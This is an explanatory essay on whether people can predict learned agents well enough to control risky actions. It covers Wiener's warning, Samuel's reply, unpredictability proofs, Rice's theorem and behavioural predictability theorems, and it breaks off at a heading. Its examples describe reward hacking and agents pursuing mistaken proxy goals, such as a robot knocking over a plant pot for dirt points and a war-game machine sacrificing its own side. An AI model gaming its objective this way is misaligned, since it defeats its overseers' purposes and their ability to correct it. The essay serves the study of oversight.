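# Can the strategies of learned agents be predicted well enough for humans to control risky actions?

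## Wiener's warning and the terms needed to discuss it

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses actions by a rule it acquired in training, using an objective and a learning method supplied by its designers. Examples include game-playing programs, many robot controllers and the language models that now operate software for their users. Because nobody writes the rule, people can't tell from the design what the system will do in a given situation, and they may not be able to predict its behaviour well enough to keep it from doing serious harm. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), described this problem at the end of the 1950s, with a checkers program as his main example.

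### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the claim that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He also rejected the conclusion drawn from that claim, that the makers can always step in and change what the machine does. He gave the argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May.

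Wiener countered the premise with the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had built at IBM. A simple game program scores each possible move using fixed weights for features such as pieces won and freedom of movement, so an opponent who finds its weak point can exploit it forever. Samuel's program changed its own weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes the procedure. The program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach by a weighted sum of features, and picked the move that led to the best position against the opponent's best replies. It then compared its earlier score for a position with the score produced by looking ahead, and shifted weight towards the features that would have brought the two scores closer. Samuel supplied 38 features but didn't specify their weights or whether each was good or bad for the player.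 The program used 16 at a time and swapped out the least useful. In a first series of 28 games, it discarded 29 different features, most of them twice. After eight or ten hours of machine play, it played better than Samuel did.

Wiener concluded from this that Samuel already lacked fully effective control of the program. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a board game, and Wiener conceded that the set of features was rigid. But people who played against the program reported tactics they had not foreseen, and Samuel had not chosen the weighting that produced them.

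Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than a person can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it. Criticism after that point can't prevent the harm, just as working brakes can't help a driver who sees the wall too late.

Wiener argued that human action, including intervention, depends on feedback. People act, observe the result and correct. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, yet they cannot stand because they cannot sense their bodies' position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch cannot control a machine without timely information. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory whose program maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning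 that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Nothing in that factory happens at electronic speed, which makes it the most instructive of his cases. What counts is a race between the harm and the correction. Wiener wrote no formula, but a simple inequality captures the condition. Let $T_{\text{harm}}$ be the time from the start of a harmful course to the point where nobody can undo it. Feedback can then prevent the harm only if

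$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}.$$

An off switch shortens only the third term on the left. The bottle manufacturer could have stopped the line in a minute and still lost the business because the first two terms were too long.

Where the inequality fails, the outcome depends on what people decided before they started the machine. Wiener therefore concluded that if the action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can intervene, the purpose put into the machine had better be "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A decade earlier, in a draft for the *New York Times* quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he had predicted that machines would do what people ask of them, which may differ from what people ought to ask.

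Wiener's gravest example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country. In *God and Golem, Inc*, completed in 1963, he added that such a machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory.

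The conclusion applies only to learning machines whose mistakes can do serious damage quickly. Samuel's program was not one of these, because the worst it could do was lose a game, and Samuel could restore an earlier setting by hand whenever the learning went wrong.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, barring an occasional malfunction, outputs only what was put into it. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

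Wiener had invited some of this criticism by comparing machines to slaves cleverer than their masters and writing that the dominance of machines foretold by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer. Arthur Samuel had the stronger argument on that point, because his checkers program shows competence without any will. He fixed the scoring term that defined the task, the advantage in pieces, and the learning never changed it. He reported that if he reversed the term's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player aims to lose pieces, and would get better at it with practice.

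Yet the give-away game also shows that the reply settles little. If a programmer enters the wrong sign by mistake, every later move still derives from what the programmer put in, and no part malfunctions, but the machine plays skilfully towards an end that the programmer did not want. Wiener's warning therefore applies even to a machine that only carries out its instructions literally.

A program's behavior can also follow from a person's instructions without that person being able to foresee it. The digits of 2 to the power of 1,000 follow from the rules of arithmetic, but someone who knows the rules still has to do the calculation to find them. Wiener gave this answer in 1963. He granted that the designer had, in one sense, built in all of the program's unexpected intelligence, but said it did not follow that the designer had foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener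 argued, he should have had no trouble beating the program, yet he lost rather consistently for a considerable period. Samuel, who was no expert, later studied the game and regained the upper hand. Wiener's inference is a little hasty, since the losses may show only that a person cannot calculate as far ahead as a computer can in thirty seconds. Samuel's 1959 paper contains a clearer example. He at first neglected a seemingly trivial detail about when the program should recompute a stored score. This caused oscillations in the learning, which he likened to those in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He had not foreseen this effect, although its cause lay entirely in his own instructions.

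The reply also fits Samuel's kind of program better than the kind that has replaced it. His program adjusted numerical weights from experience, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks observes is close in spirit to modern machine learning. But Samuel distinguished two approaches. The first used reward and punishment to shape a randomly connected network, and he expected it to lead to general-purpose learning machines, though not soon. He chose the second, a highly organised program that could learn only certain specific things, because he considered it far more efficient. Today's agents descend mostly from the first approach. Each weight in Samuel's checkers player belonged to a feature he had defined, whereas the numbers in a large neural network are not tied to predefined features, so the only "rules specified by the programmer" that remain are a training procedure and an objective.

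Samuel (1981) held to his view in comments on Wiener's work written for a colleague. He called Wiener's later concern with automation an almost paranoid obsession and judged the fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. But he also said that computers had so far been used mainly to store and process information. The good they did in that role over two decades is poor evidence about machines that learn their own strategies and act where nobody can intervene.

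### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions. For example, a robot that cleans a flat observes through its camera and bump sensors, and its actions are to drive, turn, vacuum, mop and handle bottles of cleaning fluid. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In a learned agent, the policy is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn what the agent has observed into a probability for each available action. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of action $a$ after a history $h$ of observations and earlier actions, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run, which for the robot lasts from leaving the charging dock to returning to it.

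Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train such a policy by trial and error. The designers choose a reward, a number that training tries to make as large as possible. For the robot it might be one point for every gram of dirt that reaches the bin. The robot begins with a more or less random policy and makes many thousands of runs, typically in simulated flats. After each batch of runs the training procedure changes $\theta$ so that actions which came before high scores become more likely and actions which came before low scores become less likely. Over time it moves towards a policy with a high expected total reward,

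$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over the trajectories that the policy produces.

The designers write the reward and the procedure for changing $\theta$, but not the strategy, which is the pattern of actions by which the trained robot obtains its reward. The robot may learn a sensible strategy, such as vacuuming the kitchen after meals, or it may learn to knock over a plant pot and vacuum up the soil. Grams of dirt in the bin are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the clean flat that the owner wants. Knocking over the plant pot is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

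A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to produce more text. It usually receives further training, some of it by reinforcement learning, to make it useful. It becomes an agent when developers connect its output to tools. Suppose the owner puts one in charge of the household and types a request to have the flat ready for guests by six. The surrounding software gives the model this request and the commands it may use, including starting the robot, ordering supplies and unlocking the front door. The model writes a command. The software executes it, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model for the next command. This repeats until the task ends.

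This is the same loop of observing and acting, but two features make prediction harder. Users now state part of the objective in ordinary words at the time of use, so the designers have never seen that part. And an action can be any text that the software will execute, so the designers can't list the possible actions the way they could list the robot's motors.

### What a supervisor needs to predict

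Control is people's ability to prevent, stop or correct an action before it does harm. A risky action is one whose harm would be serious and hard or impossible to undo. Leaving streaks on the mirror is a failure but not a risky action, since the owner can wipe them off. Pouring bleach onto an acidic descaler is risky because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and switching the robot off does not remove the gas. Neither definition depends on motives, and control does not require the owner to understand the robot's policy or approve each thing it does.

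"Predicting the robot" can mean at least four things for its owner, and some are much harder than others.

The most demanding forecast is of the robot's exact next action. Whether it turns left or right at the sofa may depend on a shadow, and if its policy involves chance, even someone who knows the policy completely can predict only probabilities. Knowing the next action can also be too little to judge the risk, because whether opening a bottle is dangerous depends on what the robot has already poured.

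The final outcome is often easier to predict than the actions that lead to it. Samuel could reasonably expect to lose to his program without being able to guess its moves, and the owner may be confident that the floor will be clean by six without knowing the route. But such a forecast covers only the outcome it names. In Wiener's war game, victory on points was predictable, but forecasting it would not have revealed what else the strategy would do.

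A forecast can also give the rate of a behaviour, such as knocking something over in two runs out of a hundred. The owner can then budget for broken vases. Rates are less useful for risky actions, because they don't identify which run to interrupt and because even a low rate leads to many incidents over enough runs. If a robot releases gas once in 100,000 runs and runs once a day in each of a million homes, it will release gas about ten times a day. A rate measured in one set of flats may also change under distribution shift, which occurs when the robot works in situations unlike those of its training and testing.

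Finally, one might predict a bound, which is something the agent will not do, whatever else it does. For the robot, the bound could be that it never puts bleach where there is acid. An owner who could rely on this would have the gas hazard under control without being able to predict the robot's route, its timing or the state of the floor. Similarly, the bottle manufacturer would not need to know the production schedule if it knew that the line would never run past one month's unsold stock.

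A bound on an agent's behavior requires less knowledge than exact prediction, because one can know that an agent will never take a certain action without knowing what it will do instead. But a good record is not enough to establish such a bound. Ten thousand runs without an accident are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true accident rate of about three in ten thousand.

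Somebody must name the harm before setting a bound, so Wiener's problem of the imperfectly stated purpose returns on a smaller scale. A rule that the robot never opens both bottles in one run doesn't cover the bleach that the owner poured into the sink that morning. Forbidding it to open any bottle would be safe, but the bath would stay dirty. Bounds don't work for the war game, because no single forbidden move corresponds to losing the country, and a series of individually acceptable moves might lose it. A bound is enough for control if people can say in advance which actions would cause the harm and can recognise those actions in whatever form they take. Otherwise, they also have to foresee where a course of action leads.

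## What can be proved about predicting an agent's choices

Two results about the limits of prediction are correct in a narrow sense, but neither rules out the kind of prediction that control needs. One is a short proof that nobody can predict the exact actions of an agent more intelligent than people. The other is an older theorem about computer programs, which seems to undermine even the weaker prediction that an agent will never do a certain thing. A theorem from 2025 is more informative because it gives the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out an action in circumstances where nobody has yet watched the agent.

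### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to show that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever the prediction names.
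3. Whoever can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. No person is as smart as a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

Line 1 must refer to all of the system's decisions, because someone who foresaw only a few of them could not match its performance. So the proof shows only that some decisions will go unpredicted, and one in a million would be enough. The title of the journal version, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), also refers to predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

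Yampolskiy grants that people can use statistics to predict better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. That doesn't follow, because the proof doesn't show that the dangerous decisions are among the ones people can't predict.

Line 3 has a different problem. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on advanced AI, says that anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying its moves. That person would play as well, but whether they are also as smart as Deep Blue depends on how they got the predictions. A reader's comment on the entry points out that one could in principle work through the program's calculations on paper. Given centuries, a person could predict every move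 this way while understanding nothing about chess. With a second computer and a copy of the program, they would need only minutes.

Arbital guards against this by adding that people cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". The principle is plausible with that qualification, but supervisors do have machines, and their limits are more practical. Running a copy takes about as long as running the agent, so supervisors may not be able to correct the agent before it does harm, the problem Wiener described. The copy also needs the same inputs and random numbers as the agent, so a copy of the cleaning robot would need a copy of the flat to supply its inputs.

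*Vinge's Principle* also applies only where perfect play is unachievable. People already know the best moves in noughts and crosses, so no opponent, however intelligent, could surprise them with a better one.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* reworks the proof by replacing smartness with the quality of an agent's world model, its representation of how actions lead to outcomes. It argues that the less intelligent party would have to use a less accurate model to predict behaviour that depends on a more accurate one. This version is no more secure, because a model can be worse on average but better on one subject. For example, a ferry passenger with a timetable can predict the captain's next port without knowing any seamanship. The essay considers that the weaker party might have a simpler or faster model, and replies that artificial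 neural networks already run much faster than people. That is a reasonable judgement about unaided people, but it does not prove that a less intelligent party can't have such a model.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But they argue that a usable safety test must be simpler than the agent it tests, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could run the test on itself and learn what it will decide before deliberating. They consider this impossible, which would rule out such a test. They base the impossibility on intuition and offer no proof. The intuition is good for close decisions, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent's behavior can be bounded, because someone torn between pasta and ratatouille can still be quite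 sure in advance of some things they won't do, such as eating the plate.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never opens the bleach", rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it. This impossibility does not depend on intelligence.

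For any program X, one can write a robot controller that runs X and then opens the bleach if X finishes. A checker that could classify every controller as safe or unsafe could therefore determine whether X finishes. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every X, so no such checker can exist. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction in 2021, with an AI that hurts people if a given program halts.

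Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give a more adversarial version in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect checker. An opponent can write a program that contains the checker, runs the checker on the program's own code, and then misbehaves if it passes or behaves perfectly if it fails.

The theorem depends on these contrived programs because it is about a checker that must handle every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with the example of a pocket calculator. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators because they don't pick programs at random from all possible ones. A designer can use only programs whose structure permits a proof and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't apply to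 a checker that may answer "don't know".

Melo and colleagues propose to build AI systems from a finite set of components that have the desired property, combining them only by operations that preserve it, so that every resulting system has the property too. An ordinary neural network is already guaranteed to finish, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps. If its input is $L$ bits long, someone could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and check each output.

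An input of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so checking each one is possible only in principle. The paper therefore suggests methods that need less computation, such as checking whole regions of inputs at once. Someone must also first write the function that determines whether an output is acceptable, which the paper calls the main difficulty in practice.

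Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this rescue applies only to individual systems. A single finite system can be checked (though perhaps not in any feasible time), but no algorithm covers all finite systems. Nor can any algorithm determine in general whether a system that is safe today will still be safe after it next modifies its own code. This second limit matters for learned agents because each further round of training changes the numbers $\theta$ that define the policy, and a proof about the old numbers does not cover the new ones.

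But again the result is about every possible rule of modification. Developers can permit only changes that provably preserve the property, or check each new version before they run it. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such measures as sacrifices of generality or speed, but developers can choose to accept those sacrifices, so the result doesn't make it impossible to preserve the property.

Predictions about language-model agents are harder to prove. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a language model with external storage can carry out any computation. If an agent may write and run any code, the harm can depend on what an arbitrary program does, which is the case Rice's theorem covers. A proof about the network alone would not be enough, and developers would also have to restrict what the surrounding software will execute.

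### More confidence about the result than about the moves

An opponent in Samuel's position expects to lose but cannot guess the program's moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more capable, observers become less confident about its exact moves and more confident about the final outcome.

A thought experiment with an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, makes the idea precise. Before each move, a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecasts of the game's outcome are very different, because Deep Blue chooses its moves by searching for a win and RandomBlue does not. When Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it has probably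 found something better than the spectator could see, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

The best-known example comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth line. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0, explains on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move. This figure was not AlphaGo's probability of playing it.

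*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections of the game from people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching with colleagues in London. Many in the room could not explain the move, and for the next hour or two they were unsure how the game would unfold. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match four games to one.

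During that hour or two, the spectators in London had every reason to think AlphaGo strong, so, as with Deep Blue, the surprising move should have made them more confident that it would win. That inference depends on prior evidence of competence, because a brilliant move and a blunder can look the same to someone who understands neither. A win was also never certain. In game four, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaGo*, rates as equally improbable, and AlphaGo lost.

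Two features of Go also make this kind of uncertainty easy to accept. AlphaGo's designers knew what counted as winning, because the rules define it. And no move in Go can hurt anyone, so only the result mattered.

Many learned agents have neither feature. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers would say that its goal is to reach the square. Given a pot of red paint, it might instead paint the floor, because training had instilled a preference for red ground. An observer who is sure that the robot will achieve its goal, but mistaken about what that goal is, will predict the wrong outcome. Saying that people need only know the goal therefore postpones the problem, since they would still have to learn the goal by predicting behaviour or by some other means.

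Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict harm that comes from the steps it takes, as when the cleaning robot mixes the contents of its bottles. A more competent robot is more likely to get the bathroom clean, but its competence does not rule out any way of doing so.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) examines which decisions an observer can rule out when an agent faces changed conditions. The observer has watched the agent make decisions and has seen what followed, but cannot look inside it.

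They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a world model in the form of a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from some of the others and from unobserved background factors. To work out the effect of an intervention that fixes the variable $Z$ at the value $z$, one replaces the equation for $Z$ with $Z = z$ and recalculates the other variables. The agent chooses the decision $d$ for which its model gives the highest expected utility $Y$, a measure of success between 0 and 1. The researchers claim only that these equations describe the agent's choices, not that a neural network literally contains them.

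To connect the agent's model with anything an observer can see, the researchers assume *grounding*. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision there:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d,$$

where $V$ stands for all the variables, $P_d$ for their real probabilities after decision $d$, and the hat for the agent's model. This is an assumption of competence, and a fair one for an agent with long training in that environment. An observer can then predict what the agent will choose there, simply by calculating which decision works best on average.

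In a new environment this no longer works, because many world models fit everything the observer has seen, and the agent might have any of them. The researchers call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best choice under any of these models. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

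Their Theorem 1 covers the case where the change consists of fixing $Z$ at $z$. For a situation $c$ and a decision $d$, let $m_d$ be the average success of $d$ in past cases with both $c$ and $z$. Let $p_d$ be the share of past cases under $d$ that had both, and $q_d$ the share in which $Z$ had some value other than $z$. The observer can rule out the decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

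$$\frac{m_d\,p_d}{p_d+q_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}{p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}.$$

The fraction on the left is the lowest value that any compatible world model can assign to $d$ after the change. The fraction on the right is the highest value that any of them can assign to $d^*$. If the left fraction is larger, the agent will not choose $d^*$, whichever of these models it has.

The formula becomes much simpler if success is a matter of yes or no and the agent knows nothing further about the case. Both denominators are then 1, and the condition reduces to

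$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) - 1 > 0.$$

The observer adds the share of cases in which $Z$ was $z$ and $d$ succeeded to the share in which $Z$ was $z$ and $d^*$ failed. If the sum exceeds 1, the agent will not choose $d^*$. Only cases with $Z = z$ count, because fixing $Z$ at $z$ changes nothing for them, while the agent's model could predict anything about the others.

### A medical agent with two possible world models

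Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The patient's blood pressure $Z$ is at level 0 or 1, and $Y = 1$ means a good outcome. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the agent nor the observer can see. The agent is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment works at each blood pressure. The observer wants to predict which treatment the agent will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

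The table shows two world models, A and B, that the agent might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes (A and B) | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
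| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Success rate** | | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

The two models make the same predictions when the second drug isn't given, so no number of ordinary patient records could distinguish them. Under both, treatment 1 is better for the usual population, with a success rate of 0.6 against 0.4 for treatment 0. Once the drug fixes everybody's blood pressure at level 1, an agent with model A still prefers treatment 1, expecting a success rate of 0.8 against 0.2. An agent with model B switches to treatment 0, expecting 0.8 against 0.4. The difference comes entirely from patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug has changed.

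The theorem confirms that the observer is stuck. Treatment 1 succeeded at blood pressure 1 for types 1 and 4, a share of 0.4, and treatment 0 failed at that pressure for type 1 only, a share of 0.2. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore

$$0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4,$$

which is exactly the gap in model B. In the other direction, treatment 0 succeeded at that pressure for type 4, a share of 0.2, and treatment 1 never failed at it. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 is

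$$0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8.$$

Both numbers are negative, so either treatment might be the worse one in the agent's model, and the observer can't rule out either. The observations still narrow the possibilities a little, since without them either number could have been as low as −1.

A different set of records would give a different answer. Suppose that 95% of patients have blood pressure 1 anyway. Treatment 1 succeeds at that pressure in 90% of all cases and fails in 5%, while treatment 0 fails in 60% and succeeds in 35%. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is now

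$$0.90 + 0.60 - 1 = 0.50.$$

The drug changes the blood pressure of only one patient in twenty. Even if treatment 1 failed for all of these patients and treatment 0 cured them, treatment 1 would still do better overall, by 0.90 to 0.40. So the agent will not choose treatment 0, and because there are only two options, the observer knows it will choose treatment 1.

In the simplified condition, if the decision does not affect how often $Z$ equals $z$, neither share in the sum can exceed $P(z)$, so the sum can exceed 1 only if $P(z)$ is more than a half. In the original example, only 40% of patients had blood pressure 1, so the observer could not have excluded either treatment, however clear the results in that group. Past behaviour is informative about a new environment to the extent that the new environment was already common in the old one, so it is less informative about rare emergencies.

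### How far the assumptions can give way

Real agents will not meet these conditions exactly, and Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. If the agent's probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the two bounds in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated these figures by random sampling, so the true minima may be slightly lower. In the case with common blood pressure 1, errors of that size would at worst turn 0.90 and 0.60 into 0.80 and 0.50, and the bound would still be positive, at 0.30.

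An agent might also fail to distinguish options with similar values. The observer can allow for this by requiring the advantage to exceed some threshold $\lambda$ instead of zero, though this can make fewer choices predictable. Causal knowledge can offset this by narrowing the range of compatible models, for example when the observer knows that certain hidden factors do not influence both blood pressure and recovery.

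The assumption about goals is more fragile. So far the observer has known what the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose instead that training has given it a proxy objective $Y^*$, its own notion of a healthy patient. If nothing connects $Y^*$ with $Y$, the observer can exclude nothing. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that whenever $Y$ indicates health, $Y^*$ does too with a probability of at least $\alpha$. The lowest advantage of treatment 1 is then at least

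$$\alpha\,P_{1}(z, Y{=}1) - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, this gives −0.64 in the medical example and −0.82 for treatment 0. According to the paper, this suggests that predictions can hold even when the two objectives are only loosely linked.

But a probability minus 1 is at most zero, so the expression can never be positive, and this assumption alone will not exclude any decision, even with common blood pressure 1. The observer also needs a limit on how often the proxy counts a real failure as a success, which is what happens in reward hacking. If the observer also knows that the agent recognises at least 90% of real failures as failures, the bound in that case becomes $0.81 + 0.54 - 1 = 0.35$, which again rules out treatment 0.

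The bounds also depend on the kind of change. Suppose the agent moves to an older population, in which 90% of patients have blood pressure 1 instead of 40%, and the observer knows this figure but not what caused the difference. The guaranteed bounds are then −0.55 and −1, so again neither treatment can be ruled out. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer has no information about how, Theorem 3 gives a bound of −1 for every pair of decisions, so the agent's record, however long, cannot rule out any decision.

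Two other theorems concern what the agent's model implies about the people its decisions affect. The first is about whether, according to that model, a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with a model in which they would have, so observers can never establish from behaviour alone that an agent "intends" to be unfair. They also cannot establish from behaviour alone that it is close to fair. The second theorem shows that observers can use behaviour to put some limits on how much harm the agent expects its decisions to do, compared with a default decision.

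### What would change the result

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that is competent in its old environment and always picks the option that is best according to its model, so it does not cover an agent that chooses differently in identical runs. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a world without feedback loops. It does not use the agent's statements about its own plans, because Bellot and colleagues reasonably think such statements are not obviously trustworthy.

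The observer needs to know the results of every decision, including the one it wants to rule out, which is a problem when that decision is risky. For the cleaning robot, the observer would need records of what happens when the robot mixes bleach with an acid. These are too dangerous to collect in a real bathroom, so they would have to come from a simulation, and the conclusion would be only as reliable as the simulated chemistry.

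It also matters which decision the observer can rule out, because weak predictability requires ruling out only one, which might be harmless. In the case with common blood pressure 1, the observer can be sure the agent will choose treatment 1. If that treatment damages the liver and $Y$ measures only recovery from the disease, the observer has correctly predicted a harmful choice. The prediction is still useful, provided someone checks for liver damage before the agent starts work.

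The limits in the theorem come from having only behaviour as evidence. In the medical example, an observer who could see what the agent's model predicts for patients whose blood pressure the drug changes would know whether it was model A or model B. Researchers can examine some internal states of neural networks, but not yet completely enough to do this. Designers could also build the world model themselves, or train the agent never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility. An observer who trusted that training could rule out those actions without calculating the agent's preferences. Bellot and colleagues list agents trained this way among those their framework does not describe.

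Without inspecting the agent's internals, supervisors can still test it in more environments. Theorem 2 extends the bounds to an agent that is grounded in several environments, and adding more can tighten the bounds but never loosen them. If one of the tests fixes blood pressure at level 1, as the second drug does, the uncertainty about that change disappears because the observer has seen what each treatment does there. The remaining difficulty is thinking of the right test before the agent encounters the change in use.

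## Consistent and inconsistent failures

Language-model agents behave less consistently than Bellot and colleagues' theorem assumes. Given the same task twice, an agent may act differently each time and succeed only once. A supervisor therefore needs to know how often an agent fails and whether it fails the same way each time, because a remedy for consistent failures may not help with inconsistent ones.

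### Two robots with the same failure rate

Suppose two cleaning robots each fail in a fifth of the flats they visit. The carpet robot always fails in flats with black carpets, and only there, because its sensor mistakes black carpet for the top of a staircase. The erratic robot has a 20% chance of failing on every visit, whatever the flat.

Statisticians separate these cases by splitting error into two parts:

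$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Score each visit 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $q$ be the robot's probability of failing in a given flat. Its average score there is $1-q$, which falls short of a perfect score by $q$. Bias squared is the square of that shortfall, $q^2$. Variance is the average squared distance of single visits from the robot's own average, which works out at $q(1-q)$. The two add up to $q$, the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

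$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}{\sum_i q_i},$$

where the sums run over all flats. For the carpet robot, $q$ is either 1 or 0, so the variance is zero and so is the error-incoherence. For the erratic robot, $q$ is 0.2 everywhere. Its bias squared is 0.04 and its variance 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

Testing each robot once in each flat can't tell them apart, because both fail about 20% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of standard tests of AI agents, which usually report one accuracy figure from one run.

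Sending the carpet robot back to a flat where it failed achieves nothing, but after one round of tests the owner can keep it out of those flats or repair the sensor. Testing the erratic robot doesn't show which flats to avoid. However, if someone inspects the floor after each visit, the owner can send it again after a failure, and three visits in a row will all fail only 0.8% of the time. If the job were to answer a yes-or-no question that nobody could check, the owner could use the majority answer from several attempts. Three attempts would cut the error rate from 20% to about 10%, and nine to 2%.

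A list of failures is more useful if the supervisor knows what they have in common. Knowing that the robot fails on black carpets, for example, lets the supervisor predict failures in flats it has never visited. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a way to test such an explanation. The method builds new tasks in which the agent could make the same mistake but other details differ. For example, it might turn a spreadsheet analysis into a database query while still requiring the agent to save its result. If there are at least three new tasks and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, the method attributes it to the agent. If the mistake never recurs, the original task was probably responsible.

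Some mistakes carry over from one test to the next. In *Memphis* (2026), a model called Sol worked on a simulated job that involved finding lights and stands, and it made the same mistakes in the same scenarios over three rounds. In one scenario it improvised stands every time, as it had in 14 of 16 audited trials in an earlier simulator with different code.

### The Hot Mess study

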